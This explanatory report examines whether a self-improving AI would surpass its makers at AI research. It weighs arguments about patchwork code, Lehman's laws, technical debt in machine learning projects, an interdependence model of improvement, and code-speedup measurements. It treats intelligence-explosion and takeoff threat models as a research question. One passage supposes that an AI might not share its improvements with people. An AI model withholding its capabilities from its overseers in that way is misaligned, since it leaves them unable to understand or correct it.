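# Would a self-improving AI be better than its creators at AI research? The evidence from legacy software and research productivity

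## What the claim says and how it could be tested

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves its own design, and the more capable system that results then improves the design again. Writers on AI have discussed this process since the 1960s, often calling it an "intelligence explosion", and still disagree about whether it would happen quickly, slowly or hardly at all. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, wrote in 2026 that such systems did not yet exist but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared" (reported in Der Spiegel, 2026).

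One argument for a fast process starts from the way people build things. Programmers seldom design a large system afresh. They repair what breaks, bolt on what users ask for and leave the rest alone, and after some years much of the system is legacy design: structure that it keeps because of its history, not because anyone would choose it today. If AI systems grow up like this too, they should contain a great deal of slack, and an AI able to redesign itself could take up the slack. In steps:

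1. People build AI systems by patching.
2. The patches hide large waste, perhaps many orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten).
3. An AI system at the level of its makers can see its own design and change it.
4. It will therefore find gains that its makers missed, and become a better AI researcher than they are.

Any of these can be false even if the others are true. A system can be full of patches but waste little, or it can contain waste that neither people nor AI know how to remove. An AI could also halve its own running costs without getting any better at research.

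### Where the argument comes from

The conclusion is older than the premises about patches and waste. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, reached it without them in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Because his definition includes superiority at machine design, Good described what would follow if step 4 were true but gave no reason to believe that it is.

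Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who coined the term "seed AI" in 1998, tried to explain why a self-improving AI would be better than its creators at AI research. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he accepted a critic's summary as more or less what he had meant: a first system slightly better than humans at general problem-solving starts designing better AIs, and soon leaves human intelligence far behind. His argument relies on an AI's access to its own workings. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) points out that people have profited from farming, science and computers without ever being able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the low-level algorithms of their neural circuits. An AI could do all of that. Yudkowsky also thought people were badly suited to programming,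 and in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) he compared a human writing code to someone without a visual cortex painting a picture pixel by pixel.

In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) used a standard cost model to calculate that a program of a million lines takes about 5,600 person-months, or some nine working lines per programmer per day. He also recalled a snippet of about thirty lines that fifteen researchers and graduate students had looked over for six months before anyone noticed a race condition, an error that appears only when parallel processes run in an unlucky order. He concluded that "software should not be written by people" and wanted it written instead by systems that hold formal models of their own program and hardware, watch themselves run, and can change any part of themselves. His evidence concerns the labour and reliability of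 ordinary software, though, and people who write code slowly and with errors may still produce code that runs reasonably fast.

The word "patchwork" came into this argument from biology. Lukas Gloor's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) draws on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) to list the advantages a designed mind would have over a brain. Gloor wrote that designers starting anew should be able to improve enormously on the "patchwork architecture" that evolution gave the human brain. Evolution makes small changes to what already exists, so it settles on designs that no small change can improve, even if better ones are possible. In Gloor's comparison, the brain is the patchwork and the AI is the clean design. The argument about shoddy AI systems instead compares the first version of the AI to the brain and human engineers to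 natural selection. That comparison needs its own defence, because engineers can do things evolution cannot, such as throw a design away and start over. Gloor called the arguments for an intelligence explosion intriguing but speculative.

An ugly design is also weaker evidence of waste than it seems. Brian Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, recalls thinking as a student that AI programs were "just a bunch of hacks". Cognitive science changed his mind, because the brain's algorithms can look just as dumb up close and still work. The economist Robin Hanson went further in a passage that appears in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a web page of objections and replies. He argued that minds, "like cities, best improve gradually", because their parts depend on one another so intricately that nobody knows enough to redesign the whole. If Hanson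 is right, some apparent patches are hard-won adjustments that a redesign would lose.

### Slow code and tangled code

"Waste" in the second premise covers both run-time waste and maintenance burden. Run-time waste is computing work that better code or a better algorithm would avoid. Maintenance burden is the human or AI effort that a system's disorder adds to each change, however fast the system runs. Much of this burden comes from technical debt, the extra future work that programmers create when they choose a quick solution.

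A program that wastes computing is not necessarily hard to maintain. Suppose a shop's program checks a list of a million orders for duplicates. A beginner's version compares every order with every other, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. A better version keeps a table of the orders it has already seen and looks each new one up, which takes about a million lookups. The beginner's version uses more than 100,000 times as much computing as it needs to, but it is only six clear lines long and easy to replace. Now suppose that the shop's rule for what counts as a duplicate is repeated in forty places across the company's programs, and that several copies contain exceptions added for a customer who has since left. Every copy runs as fast as it could, so no computing is wasted, but the rule is hard to maintain because changing it means finding all forty copies and guessing which exceptions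 still matter.

Complaints about shoddy patches are mostly about the burden of working with the code. A claim that many orders of magnitude of improvement are possible is about run-time waste or poor training efficiency (efficiency here means how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level of ability). Evidence for one kind of claim does not support the other. For example, cleaning up tangled code would let a laboratory make changes faster, but would not by itself reduce the computation needed to run any model.

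The two can even conflict, because fast code is often not clean. Omohundro described how programmers make programs faster but larger by writing out loops in full, adding separate code for special cases and storing answers in advance. In the extreme, the program becomes one enormous lookup table. An AI that removed only run-time waste might leave its own system more tangled than before.

### The layers of an AI system

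Where either kind of waste could occur depends on the AI stack, the layers of an AI system from the chips up to the tools around the model. Companies keep the sizes of their newest systems secret, so this report uses Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model that Meta released openly in 2024, as the example for chips, data and weights. The line counts are rough order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Layer | What it contains | Rough size | Where it came from |
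|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors that do the arithmetic | 16,000 chips for training, each with 80 billion transistors | Engineers with design software |
| Low-level code | Operating system, compilers, and kernels (small programs that each carry out one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on a chip) | Tens of millions of lines; a single kernel has tens to thousands | Programmers |
| Training code | The model's layout, the learning rule, and software that spreads the work over many chips | A few hundred lines at the core, up to millions with the libraries beneath | Programmers |
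| Training data | Text and code, cut into word fragments called tokens | About 15 trillion tokens | People writing for other purposes, then filtering programs |
| Weights | The numbers that the model learns in training, which hold most of its ability | 405 billion numbers | The training process |
| Tools around the model | Instructions, search, memory, ways to run programs | From about a hundred lines to hundreds of thousands | Programmers, often with AI help |

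Fifty million lines of code, at forty characters a line, come to 2 gigabytes. The weights of Llama 3.1 take up about 800 gigabytes, and no programmer chose any of them. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them all to reduce the model's errors at predicting the next token. The essay *AI Is Not Software* compares AI to a meeting held by video call. Software carries the meeting, but the meeting is not software, and nobody can fix a bad one by editing the conferencing program. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff*, luzr, had earlier guessed that an AI's working code would be small and already well optimised, while the mind itself would be a mass of learned coefficients that the AI might find very hard to reorganise.

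The code layers therefore resemble a heap of patches, but the weights fit that description poorly. If the weights are wasteful, the cause is the learning method or the data, and tidying the code won't fix it. An AI would have to change the method and train a successor. Changing even a few lines of the learning rule alters every weight in the next model. Another commenter on *Hard Takeoff* remarked that for an AI, building a new AI and improving itself are "pretty much the same thing". That is true in principle, but editing a program can take minutes, while a large training run can take months on thousands of chips.

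### Whether an AI would understand AI

An early objection to the third premise is that being made of software doesn't make an AI an expert in software, just as having DNA doesn't make people geneticists. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall made a similar argument in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex*. He argued that the average person knows nothing about how an AI works, so an AI of average human ability need not know anything about it either. To improve its own code significantly, it would have to outdo a whole sector of very able people, each of whom has spent a career on one of thousands of techniques.

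Tomasik points out that people could already read the source code of the AI systems of his day, which were far less intelligent than their makers. Improving something less intelligent than oneself should be easier than improving an equal, so if access to source code were enough to start an intelligence explosion, he argues, one should have started already.

The usual reply drops the idea that an AI has privileged knowledge of itself and points to plainer advantages. A person can keep only a few things in mind at once, and Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, himself listed a narrow channel to long-term memory, ageing and death among the limits on any single scientist. A computer system can hold much more of a large program in working memory and check the ten-thousandth line as carefully as the first. Once one copy has learned something, its owners can run thousands of copies that know it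 too. Gloor notes that copying also makes it easy to try many variants and keep the best. Hall doubted that an AI would be so patient with dull work. He thought any intelligent mind would almost certainly be able to get bored, and would build a machine to do such work, as people do.

This is a good reply, but it changes the premise. Memory, patience and copying help with any code, not just the AI's own. A language model, much like a graduate student, knows about AI because it learned from what people had written on the subject. So the third premise can hold without any special ability to introspect, provided the AI is a skilled programmer and researcher. Hall expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but programming was among the first skilled jobs that AI systems took on.

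### Better than whom

"Better than its creators" can mean better than one researcher, better than the laboratory that built the system, or better than the whole field of AI research with all its tools. Good's definition requires the machine to be better than any one person, however clever. Speed matters a lot in that comparison. Hall estimated that ten years of hardware progress after the first human-level AI would let the same program run a thousand times as fast as a person thinks, so it could read a book in a second and take a college course in ten minutes.

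A laboratory would be harder for an AI to outperform than a single researcher, because it has many staff with different training, knowledge of which experiments failed, and control of the computing power. Hall argued that a scientific community is not bound by the limits of an individual. He concluded that AIs would have to reach the level of research scientists and also form a community before self-improvement could run without limit. Copying an AI would immediately provide the numbers for a community, but it is less clear whether it would provide the variety. Hall valued a community because its members have different biases and one of them may have the right bias for the problem, whereas copies of a single model all start with the same biases.

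Outdoing the whole field is harder still, because the field improves as the AI does. Tomasik quotes an online commenter who says that anything programmers could build into a near-human AI to help it develop software would already be in the tools that ordinary programmers use. The AI would then be competing with people who have the previous AI. In a sketch of a view he attributes roughly to Hanson, Yudkowsky also wrote that no single agent contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science, and that human-level AIs would not change this. One answer, in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, is that engineers cannot install an AI's algorithm in their own brains, and that the AI might not share its improvements anyway. The first point is true, but people can use tools without installing them in their brains. The second is stronger, because a company that kept its best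 system to itself and ran enough copies of it could outpace everyone else.

### Measurements that would decide each premise

Patching is the easiest to check. Researchers can compare how long programmers take to make similar changes in tidy and untidy parts of the same codebase, and see whether these changes take longer as the system ages.

The waste has to be measured separately for each layer. For code, engineers can compare the useful arithmetic a chip performs with the most it could perform. If a training run already reaches 40 per cent of the peak, perfect code could speed up that arithmetic by at most a factor of 2.5, and any further gain would have to come from needing less arithmetic. For learning methods, the relevant record is algorithmic progress, the rise in training efficiency that comes from better methods and data rather than from more or faster chips. Past gains prove that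 there was waste, but how much is left is unknown because nobody knows the least computation that a given ability requires.

A laboratory can test whether an AI can usefully change its own design by giving it the real code of a similar system and tracking which of its changes last. The laboratory can measure whether a kernel runs faster within an hour, but it needs months to learn whether each change makes the next one easier or harder, and whether a complete rewrite works better than a series of repairs.

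Testing the final step, to a better researcher, requires matched contests in which an AI and human experts work on the same research problem with the same computing budget. The problem has to be new, because reproducing an answer from the training data is little evidence of research ability. The budget has to be equal because research may face a compute bottleneck, in which the computing power available for experiments limits the progress of even a clever researcher. If the AI won, it would still be unclear whether each gain helps to produce the next. Yudkowsky called this the question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", and Tomasik framed it with simple growth equations. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argued that the case for explosive growth rests on assumptions with too little support. Economists quantify the effect as the returns to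 research effort, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

An AI can't be tested against the whole field, because its rivals would be using AI too. As the nearest substitute, a laboratory could measure how much its progress slows when its researchers work without AI, and how much it slows when the AI works without them.

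## How patches accumulate and make a system harder to improve

Programmers patch because a patch usually takes less work at the time. Later, the patch makes other changes harder, even ones that seem to have nothing to do with it. In an invented example, a town library has a small program that runs every night, looks for overdue books, adds ten pence a day to each borrower's fine and sends an email.

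1. The library decides that its staff should not pay fines. The member records don't show who is staff, but staff cards happen to begin with a 9, so a programmer adds a line that skips those cards. This takes half an hour. Adding a proper "type of member" entry to every record would take two days.
2. The manager wants a monthly report of the fines owed. A second programmer copies the calculation into a new program, including the line about the 9, in two hours.
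3. The library starts lending laptops, with a fine of £5 a day. The records have no entry for the type of item either, so the program now looks for the word "laptop" in the title. The change takes two hours, but nobody remembers the copy in the report, and it takes another day to work out why the totals are wrong. Anyone who returns *Laptop Repair for Beginners* late also owes £5 a day.
4. The library merges with the one in the next town, where ordinary cards begin with a 9. New cards for everyone would cost too much, so a programmer adds an exception: a 9 means staff only on cards from the old town. First, though, she has to find every place where the 9 matters, including the lock on the staff door, which a contractor had set up using the same rule. That takes three days.
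5. The council abolishes fines for children. This takes a week, most of it spent reading old code and testing.

Exempting children is no bigger a request than exempting staff, yet it takes eighty times as long. The proper repair would also take longer now, perhaps a month, because it would mean sorting the members of two towns into types and changing three systems. So the programmer patches again. Changes became slower even though nobody was careless, because each quick fix made something new depend on a fact that nobody had written down, and every later change had to work around that dependency.

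The program still finishes its nightly run in under a second, so all the damage is maintenance burden.

### Lehman's laws and the open-source record

In 1969, Meir Lehman began the study of how real programs change over time by examining programming at IBM, hoping to make the company better at it. Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues (2013) recount in *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* that IBM took little notice. Lehman published three "laws of software evolution" in 1974, based on one case, the operating system OS/360. By 1996 he had rewritten them several times and expanded the list to eight. Under the law of continuing change, people must keep adapting a system or it becomes less and less satisfactory to use. Under the law of increasing complexity, which Lehman first called a law of entropy, these changes make the system more complex and harder to change again, unless people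 work to keep the complexity down.

Lehman meant the laws only for what he called E-type programs, which deal with some part of human life, as the library's program does, and have to change when the world changes. An S-type program has a fixed specification and needs no further changes once it meets that specification. The AI stack contains something close to both. A kernel that multiplies matrices is close to S-type because it has an exact mathematical specification, although new chips give engineers reasons to rewrite it. The tools around a model are closer to E-type because their users have new demands every month. So Lehman's reasoning suggests that mess is most likely in the tools and least likely in the kernels, where inefficient code would waste the most computing.

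Once open-source projects had put their full histories online, other researchers could check the laws. Herraiz and colleagues tabulate nine main studies, all of which confirmed the laws of continuing change and continuing growth. Eight found evidence against the law of increasing complexity, and the one that supported it was a qualitative review with no measurements.

Many of these tests were indirect, so they are weaker evidence against the idea that patches slow a system down than they seem. Several measured only size, on the assumption that complexity would slow growth. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, instead grew at an increasing rate for years. In a sample of 8,621 open-source projects, about 40 per cent showed accelerating growth, and these were mostly large projects with many contributors. But a project that keeps attracting programmers can grow faster even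 while each change takes more work. Israeli and Feitelson measured complexity directly in Linux in 2010 and found that the average per function was falling because programmers kept adding small, simple functions. These additions did not make the difficult old functions any easier.

A project with a small, stable team makes a better test. *Studying the laws of software evolution in a long-lived FLOSS project* (Gonzalez-Barahona, Robles and colleagues, 2013) tracks glibc, a basic code library that most Linux systems use, from 1991 to 2011. For most of that time, no more than about six people were making changes to it. The length of the median file, a rough measure of complexity, rose until about 1998 and then practically stopped rising. The researchers saw no evidence that the work was getting harder, but they could not tell whether the law had failed or the programmers had been tidying up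 the code. The law's "unless" clause allows for tidying up, which makes the law almost impossible to refute, because that work can always be given as the reason complexity stayed flat.

Reviewers disagree about how often Lehman's law of increasing complexity holds. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) counts it among the laws that hold for most open-source projects, though not all. The result depends heavily on how complexity is measured. *Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016) describes a study of 108 fairly small projects that combined how strongly the parts depend on each other with how poorly the contents of each part fit together. By that measure, 38 projects became more complex and 17 became less so, and 11 of those 17 were growing at the time. Complexity can also change in bursts. *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source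 Code Changes* (2025) reports stretches of only fifty changes in which a project's entropy doubled and then dropped by 10 to 50 per cent, which fits badly with the smooth growth Lehman expected.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than Lehman's. Complexity tends to build up, but ordinary upkeep can stop the buildup and sometimes reverse it, so an old system is not necessarily full of patches.

Evidence from inside a company is closer to the library story than to an eightyfold rise over five changes. *Does Code Decay?* (Eick, Graves and colleagues, 1998) examined the change history of a telephone switching system with millions of lines of code and more than fifteen years of edits. It defined indices to serve as symptoms and predictors of decay, and found "mixed but on the whole persuasive" statistical evidence that the code was decaying. The system's developers agreed. There were also hints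 that work done purely to improve the code slowed the decay. *The Impact of a Major Security Event* cites two other studies that support a link between complexity and harder maintenance. In one, bugs increased with the number of separate paths through the code. In the other, the number of paths per line helped predict how productive maintenance work would be.

### Ageing and ignorant surgery

In 1994 the computer scientist David Parnas described two causes of "software aging" that are combined in the library story. He called the first lack of movement. The first program he built for others to use, in 1960, would still do its job perfectly on the right computer, but nobody would want it because users had come to expect instant responses, menus and much else. The second, which he called ignorant surgery, happens when people who never understood the original design change the program in ways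 that don't fit it. After that, anyone who works on it has to know both the original rules and the exceptions. In a passage that the open-source organisation Eclipse reproduces, Parnas concludes that after many such changes "nobody understands the modified product", not even its designers. Changes then take longer and are more likely to introduce bugs.

Ignorant surgery happens partly because knowledge is lost, as when the person who knew what the 9 meant has left or forgotten. An AI could have an advantage over people here if it could read all the code and its whole history before each change, because it would recover some of that knowledge. But it couldn't recover what nobody recorded, which may include the reasons for some of the exceptions.

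### How much of the work could disappear

Frederick Brooks's *No Silver Bullet* (1986) offers a way to put a limit on how much faster the work would go if an AI, or a better tool, cleared away all the mess. It divides the difficulty of software into accidental and essential parts. Accidental difficulty comes from the means of expression, such as awkward programming languages, slow machines and the labour of turning an idea into code. Essential difficulty lies in the idea itself, in the "interlocking concepts" that the program has to get right. In the library, the card numbers are an accidental difficulty, but whether a child who borrows a laptop should pay a fine is an essential one, because someone would have to settle it however clean the code was.

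Brooks thought that the hard part of building software was specifying, designing and testing the concepts, and that errors of expression were "fuzz" compared with the conceptual errors in most systems. He also thought that most of the big past gains in productivity had come from removing accidental obstacles. *No Silver Bullet* argues in its abstract that removing all accidental work cannot make programmers ten times as productive unless that work takes up more than nine tenths of all effort. If a share *a* of the work is accidental, removing it all multiplies productivity by 1/(1 − *a*). Productivity doubles if half the work is accidental, and a thousandfold gain would require 99.9 per cent of the work to be accidental. Brooks concluded that no single development promised even a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade.

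Brooks's arithmetic is evidence against expecting an improvement of several orders of magnitude from tidying alone. But it holds only if the essential work continues at the old speed. Brooks was writing about tools for human designers. An AI that specified, designed and tested software itself, faster than people, would speed up the essential work too. The gain would then come from the AI's ability as a designer and have little to do with the patches. Brooks's limit also doesn't apply to run-time waste, because it concerns only the programmers' labour.

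### Debt in machine learning systems

Machine learning adds sources of technical debt that a library program doesn't have. Sculley and colleagues first drew attention to them in 2015, according to *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026). One source is entangled inputs. Suppose a bank trains a model to predict late payments from customers' income, rent and age. These inputs are related, so training spreads the predictive work across all three. If the bank then changes how it records rent, the best weights for income and age also change, so the bank can't adjust one weight in isolation. Another source is glue code, which carries data into and out of a general-purpose learning package. It can grow much larger than the learning code, and it ties the system to the quirks of one package, which makes it hard to move to a better one.

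More recently, Selvanayagam and colleagues compared 159 software projects built around large language models (LLMs) with 159 older machine learning projects and 159 ordinary ones. They used a trained classifier to find comments in which programmers admit to a shortcut, such as "TODO: fix this properly". It flagged 3.95 per cent of comments in the LLM projects, 4.10 per cent in the older machine learning projects and 3.23 per cent in the ordinary ones. Admitted shortcuts were therefore about a quarter more common in both kinds of machine learning project than in ordinary software, a smaller gap than in an earlier study by Bhatia and colleagues, which found them twice as common in machine learning software.

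These percentages are rough. The researchers checked 377 of the flagged comments from LLM projects by hand and found that 44 per cent were not admissions of debt, so the true figure for those projects is probably nearer 2 per cent. The LLM projects are also much younger than the others, so a similar level may mean that debt built up faster in them.

Programmers in LLM projects eventually removed about half of all comments admitting a shortcut, but only 4.2 per cent of those that were the first in their file. The results for the other two groups of projects were similar. Selvanayagam and colleagues infer that early compromises become part of the structure and later ones get cleaned up. This is plausible, though the 4.2 per cent figure probably makes the debt look more permanent than it is, because programmers sometimes fix a problem and leave the comment behind. Debt can also disappear when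 programmers delete whole files. In 2021 a typical file in the machine learning projects had gone 10 days before its first admitted shortcut. When the team measured again in 2025, the figure was 441 days, which they attribute to programmers having since deleted or settled many of their experimental files.

After discarding false alarms and comments too vague to classify, Selvanayagam and colleagues had 143 comments from LLM projects in which programmers admitted to technical debt. About 11 per cent described code that was waiting for somebody else to update a library, and another 6 per cent described workarounds for faults or gaps in other people's models and tools. An AI that rewrote its own code would not clear those debts unless it also rewrote the software underneath. Only 4.9 per cent, or about seven comments, were about postponed work to make code run faster on particular chips, such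 as writing a better kernel. The debt that programmers admit to is mainly a maintenance burden, though they may not know about most of the run-time waste in their code.

Prompts, the written instructions that a program sends to a model, also accumulate technical debt. For *PromptDebt* (2025), Aljohani and Do searched more than 93,000 files for admitted shortcuts and found that the largest category specific to LLMs concerned prompts. A prompt that has grown by patching is harder to maintain and also costs more to run, because the model has to process every word each time. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) argues that most of this debt never appears in comments. A prompt may contain an "IMPORTANT!!!" that nobody can explain, and without a test for what the prompt should achieve, nobody can find out whether deleting the phrase does any harm. An AI would have the same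 difficulty unless it built the missing test first. An AI may also add to the debt, since *A Survey on Large Language Model Impact on Software Evolvability and Maintainability* (2026) lists unnecessary complexity among the weaknesses of AI-written code.

### A formula for interdependence

In all these cases, a change is hard to make because other things depend on what it alters. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues modeled this mathematically in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009, final version 2011). In their model, a technology consists of many parts, each with a cost, which could be money, time or computing. An inventor picks a part at random and replaces it. That part and the parts that depend on it, *d* parts in total, then get new random costs. The inventor keeps the change if the new costs add up to less than the old ones, and otherwise undoes it.

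Suppose that costs lie between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If *d* is 1, no part affects any other. A replacement for a part that costs 0.1 then has a one in ten chance of being cheaper, and a replacement for a part that costs 0.05 has a one in twenty chance, so halving the cost makes success half as likely. If *d* is 3, replacing one part also changes the costs of two others, and the three new costs must total less than the old three. A cheaper part doesn't help if it raises the other two costs by more than it saves. If the old total is 0.1, the chance of an improvement is 0.1³/6, or one in 6,000. At 0.05 it is one in 48,000, so halving the total makes success one-eighth as likely.

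After enough attempts, the cost of the whole technology follows a power law:

cost ∝ *t*^(−1/(γ*d*))

Here *t* is the number of attempts so far, and γ (gamma) stands for how hard it is to find a better version of a single part. In the example above γ is 1, which gives these results:

| | *d* = 1 | *d* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost after doubling the total number of attempts | 50% of what it was | About 79% of what it was |
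| Total attempts needed to halve the cost | 2 times as many | 8 times as many |
| To cut it to a tenth | 10 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
| To cut it to a thousandth | 1,000 times as many | 1 billion times as many |

Suppose copies of an AI could make a thousand times as many attempts as human engineers had ever made. If the parts were independent, the copies would cut the cost to a thousandth, but if each part affected two others, they would cut it only to a tenth. When cost means computing and attempts represent research effort, the exponent 1/(γ*d*) corresponds to *r*, the returns to research effort. The exponent is 1 for independent parts and a third when *d* is 3.

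In the long run, a huge system improves as fast as a small one if its parts depend on equally few others. Real designs are uneven, and the parts that improve most slowly eventually account for most of the cost. If only one or two such bottlenecks remain, the model produces long periods without improvement and an occasional large jump.

McNerney and colleagues point out that when γ*d* is 3, each doubling brings costs down to about 80 per cent of their previous level, a common figure in records of industrial costs. But they also say that γ is hard to measure on its own, so a value could be chosen to fit almost any record. As a proper test, they proposed comparing the dependencies in many real designs with how fast each technology had improved. The model also assumes that a better version of every part always exists, so it can show how slowly random search would remove waste but not how much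 waste a system contains.

The model's most important assumption for AI is that the search for improvements is random. McNerney and colleagues accept that an intelligent designer should do better by drawing on science and past designs. They say γ depends partly on how effective inventors are, so a better researcher could lower it. If γ fell from 1 to a half, the thousand-fold increase in attempts with *d* at 3 would cut the cost to a hundredth instead of a tenth. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) objects that models of this family leave out the exchange between science and technology, which can change what the parts are.

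The model also fits code much better than the weights of a language model. Training calculates, for every weight at once, which direction of change would reduce the error, rather than replacing a few weights at random and keeping the replacements that help. Interdependence is a serious obstacle to an inventor who has to guess, but it hinders training much less because training can compute the effect of each change on the whole. This is why language models improve with training even though few things are as interdependent as their billions of weights, which the model implies should hardly improve at all.

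### Cities and browsers

In *Is The City-ularity Near?*, a satirical post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson makes a similar case without the mathematics by comparing minds with cities. He starts from the land around New York, which one estimate valued at $5.5 trillion in 2002. The land is valuable mainly because of how the city is organised, yet most of that organisation is a legacy of the days of horses and typewriters, and nobody understands at a deep level why it works. Hanson imagines geniuses who discover a mathematical theory of cities, build a perfect one, earn trillions from it and spend the money on a war machine. Nobody worries about this, he writes, because a city works well mostly by getting lots of details right. Building on an empty site makes change easier, but that only helps builders who already know which changes are improvements.

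A reply under the post on Overcoming Bias cites New Songdo, a South Korean city built from scratch. The city shows that people can raise the money for a new city, so they must lack the knowledge of how to make one dramatically better. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, reproduces a later version of the argument, in which Hanson adds that high-level architecture had made only a modest difference to performance in sixty years of AI research.

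The comparison explains well why an old and ugly design can be hard to beat, but it is less convincing about how fast designs can improve. City planners can't test a hundred street layouts overnight on copies of New York, but AI researchers routinely do something similar with small models, most of which they discard. Each new large model also usually starts from random weights, so in a sense laboratories keep building on empty sites. They do carry over the method, which contains the details Hanson had in mind. The analogy can't settle whether those details improve only gradually, so we have to check the record of research.

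Software engineers also reply that designers can limit how much the parts of a system depend on each other. In a modular system, each part connects to the others only through a few agreed points of contact, so a programmer can freely change the code inside it. In McNerney's model, modularity lowers *d*. The library could have put the rule for who pays fines in one small piece of code, used by both the notices and the report. Exempting children would then have meant changing only that code.

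MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin measured the effect of one such deliberate effort in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006). They compared Linux with the web browser Mozilla, which began as a company's private product before its code became public. They used design structure matrices, the same kind of table on which McNerney and colleagues built their model. Each part of the program has a row and a column, and a mark shows where one part depends on another. The first public version of Mozilla was less modular than Linux. Its developers then redesigned it with the stated aim of making it more modular. The redesigned version was significantly more modular than the earlier one, and also more modular than Linux.

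So people can deliberately reduce the tangle in a large working program, without waiting for many small repairs to add up. That counts against the strong version of Hanson's view, at least for code. It doesn't show that Mozilla then improved faster. *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution*, by the same three researchers, says academics often assert that modular designs are more "evolvable", and it set out to test the idea because few measurements supported it. The redesign also kept the product a web browser, which is a much smaller undertaking than replacing the system outright. And since human programmers carried it out, an AI isn't needed to make code more modular. A laboratory that already keeps its code modular has less to gain from an AI doing this.

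### Programmers' experience and takeoff speed

If long experience of tangled systems teaches people something about self-improving AI, experienced programmers should hold different views from everyone else. To check this, Tomasik, who had spent four years as a software engineer at Microsoft, charted people's views against a crude estimate of their years of work on commercial software and published the result on his website, Reducing Suffering (2014). The views ranged from a "soft" takeoff, in which AI advances gradually enough for others to adapt and compete, to a "hard" one, in which it advances too fast for either. The chart included 16 people at first and later 23. In general, those with more years in the industry expected a softer takeoff.

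Bill Gates and Paul Christiano were exceptions. Gates, who had about twenty years of commercial software experience by Tomasik's estimate, expected AI to become extremely powerful very quickly once somebody worked out how to build it. Christiano, then a graduate student, thought a sudden leap was very unlikely.

Tomasik lists most of the chart's faults himself. He chose mainly people whose views he already knew, so the sample is not random. He assigned many of the positions based on his own reading of what people had written. Gates had been at Microsoft for 33 years, but Tomasik lowered the figure to allow for time spent running the business. He placed Elon Musk among those expecting a hard takeoff partly by inference from how soon Musk expected human-level AI and how much it worried him. Age may explain part of the pattern, because older people have had more time to gain experience. When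 another reader plotted the same forecasters by year of birth, the younger ones tended to expect a harder takeoff. The forecasters also fell into two camps that read and argued with their own members, so the 23 names may represent far fewer than 23 independent opinions.

Even if the pattern is real, it can be interpreted in two ways. Someone who has spent thirty years on large systems has seen promising redesigns run late and small changes break distant parts of a system. An outsider who reasons about AI in the abstract can easily overlook such trouble, so the veterans' doubts may be well founded. But their firsthand knowledge is of how hard the work is for people. In 2014, none of them had seen an AI that could program as well as they could, and they may have given too much weight to the difficulty and too little to an ability nobody had yet observed. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist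 on the chart, told Tomasik that being too close to something can hide the big picture, and that the Uber drivers he asked were never worried about self-driving cars.

A larger survey of AI experts, which Tomasik cites for comparison, avoids some of these problems. The median answers were a 10 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within two years of reaching human level, and a 75 per cent chance that they would within thirty years. That is close to the veterans' view, but we can't tell from the survey whether experience led people to it. Following the same people over time would be a better way to find out. Tomasik offered himself as one case. He had come to think a soft takeoff quite likely only in the previous year, because of what he had read.

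## How much speed better-written code could recover

Tangled code mostly slows down its maintainers, but code can also waste computing on an enormous scale. The best-known measurement of this waste comes from Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020), they argued that transistors cannot shrink much further, so software would have to supply more of the future gains in speed. Their example was a four-line calculation in the programming language Python. According to Mytton, in *Paper notes*, rewriting it in the language C made it 47 times as fast, and tuning it for the processor made it 62,806 times as fast as the original. If AI systems ran on code as inefficient as the Python version, a capable AI programmer could speed them up by almost five orders of magnitude.

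### From six hours to four tenths of a second

The program multiplies two matrices (tables of numbers), each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Every entry in the answer is a sum of 4,096 products, so the program does about 137 billion multiplications and additions. Most of the computation in language models is this same operation. *Writing Fast Task-Parallel Code Using OpenCilk* (Schardl, 2024) presents a classroom version of the example on a machine with 18 processor cores. Schardl was one of Leiserson's co-authors, and his total speedup is slightly smaller than the published one.

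| Version | Running time (seconds) | Gain from this step | Total gain | Share of the machine's peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | | 1 | 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 9 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 18 | 0.014% |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5 | 118 | 0.09% |
| Compiler's optimizer switched on | 55 | 3.3 | 385 | 0.3% |
| All 18 cores in use | 3.0 | 18 | 6,921 | 5.4% |
| Work divided into blocks | 1.3 | 2.3 | 16,197 | 12.6% |
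| Compiler uses vector instructions | 0.70 | 1.9 | 30,272 | 23.5% |
| Programmer picks vector instructions | 0.39 | 1.8 | 53,292 | 41.7% |

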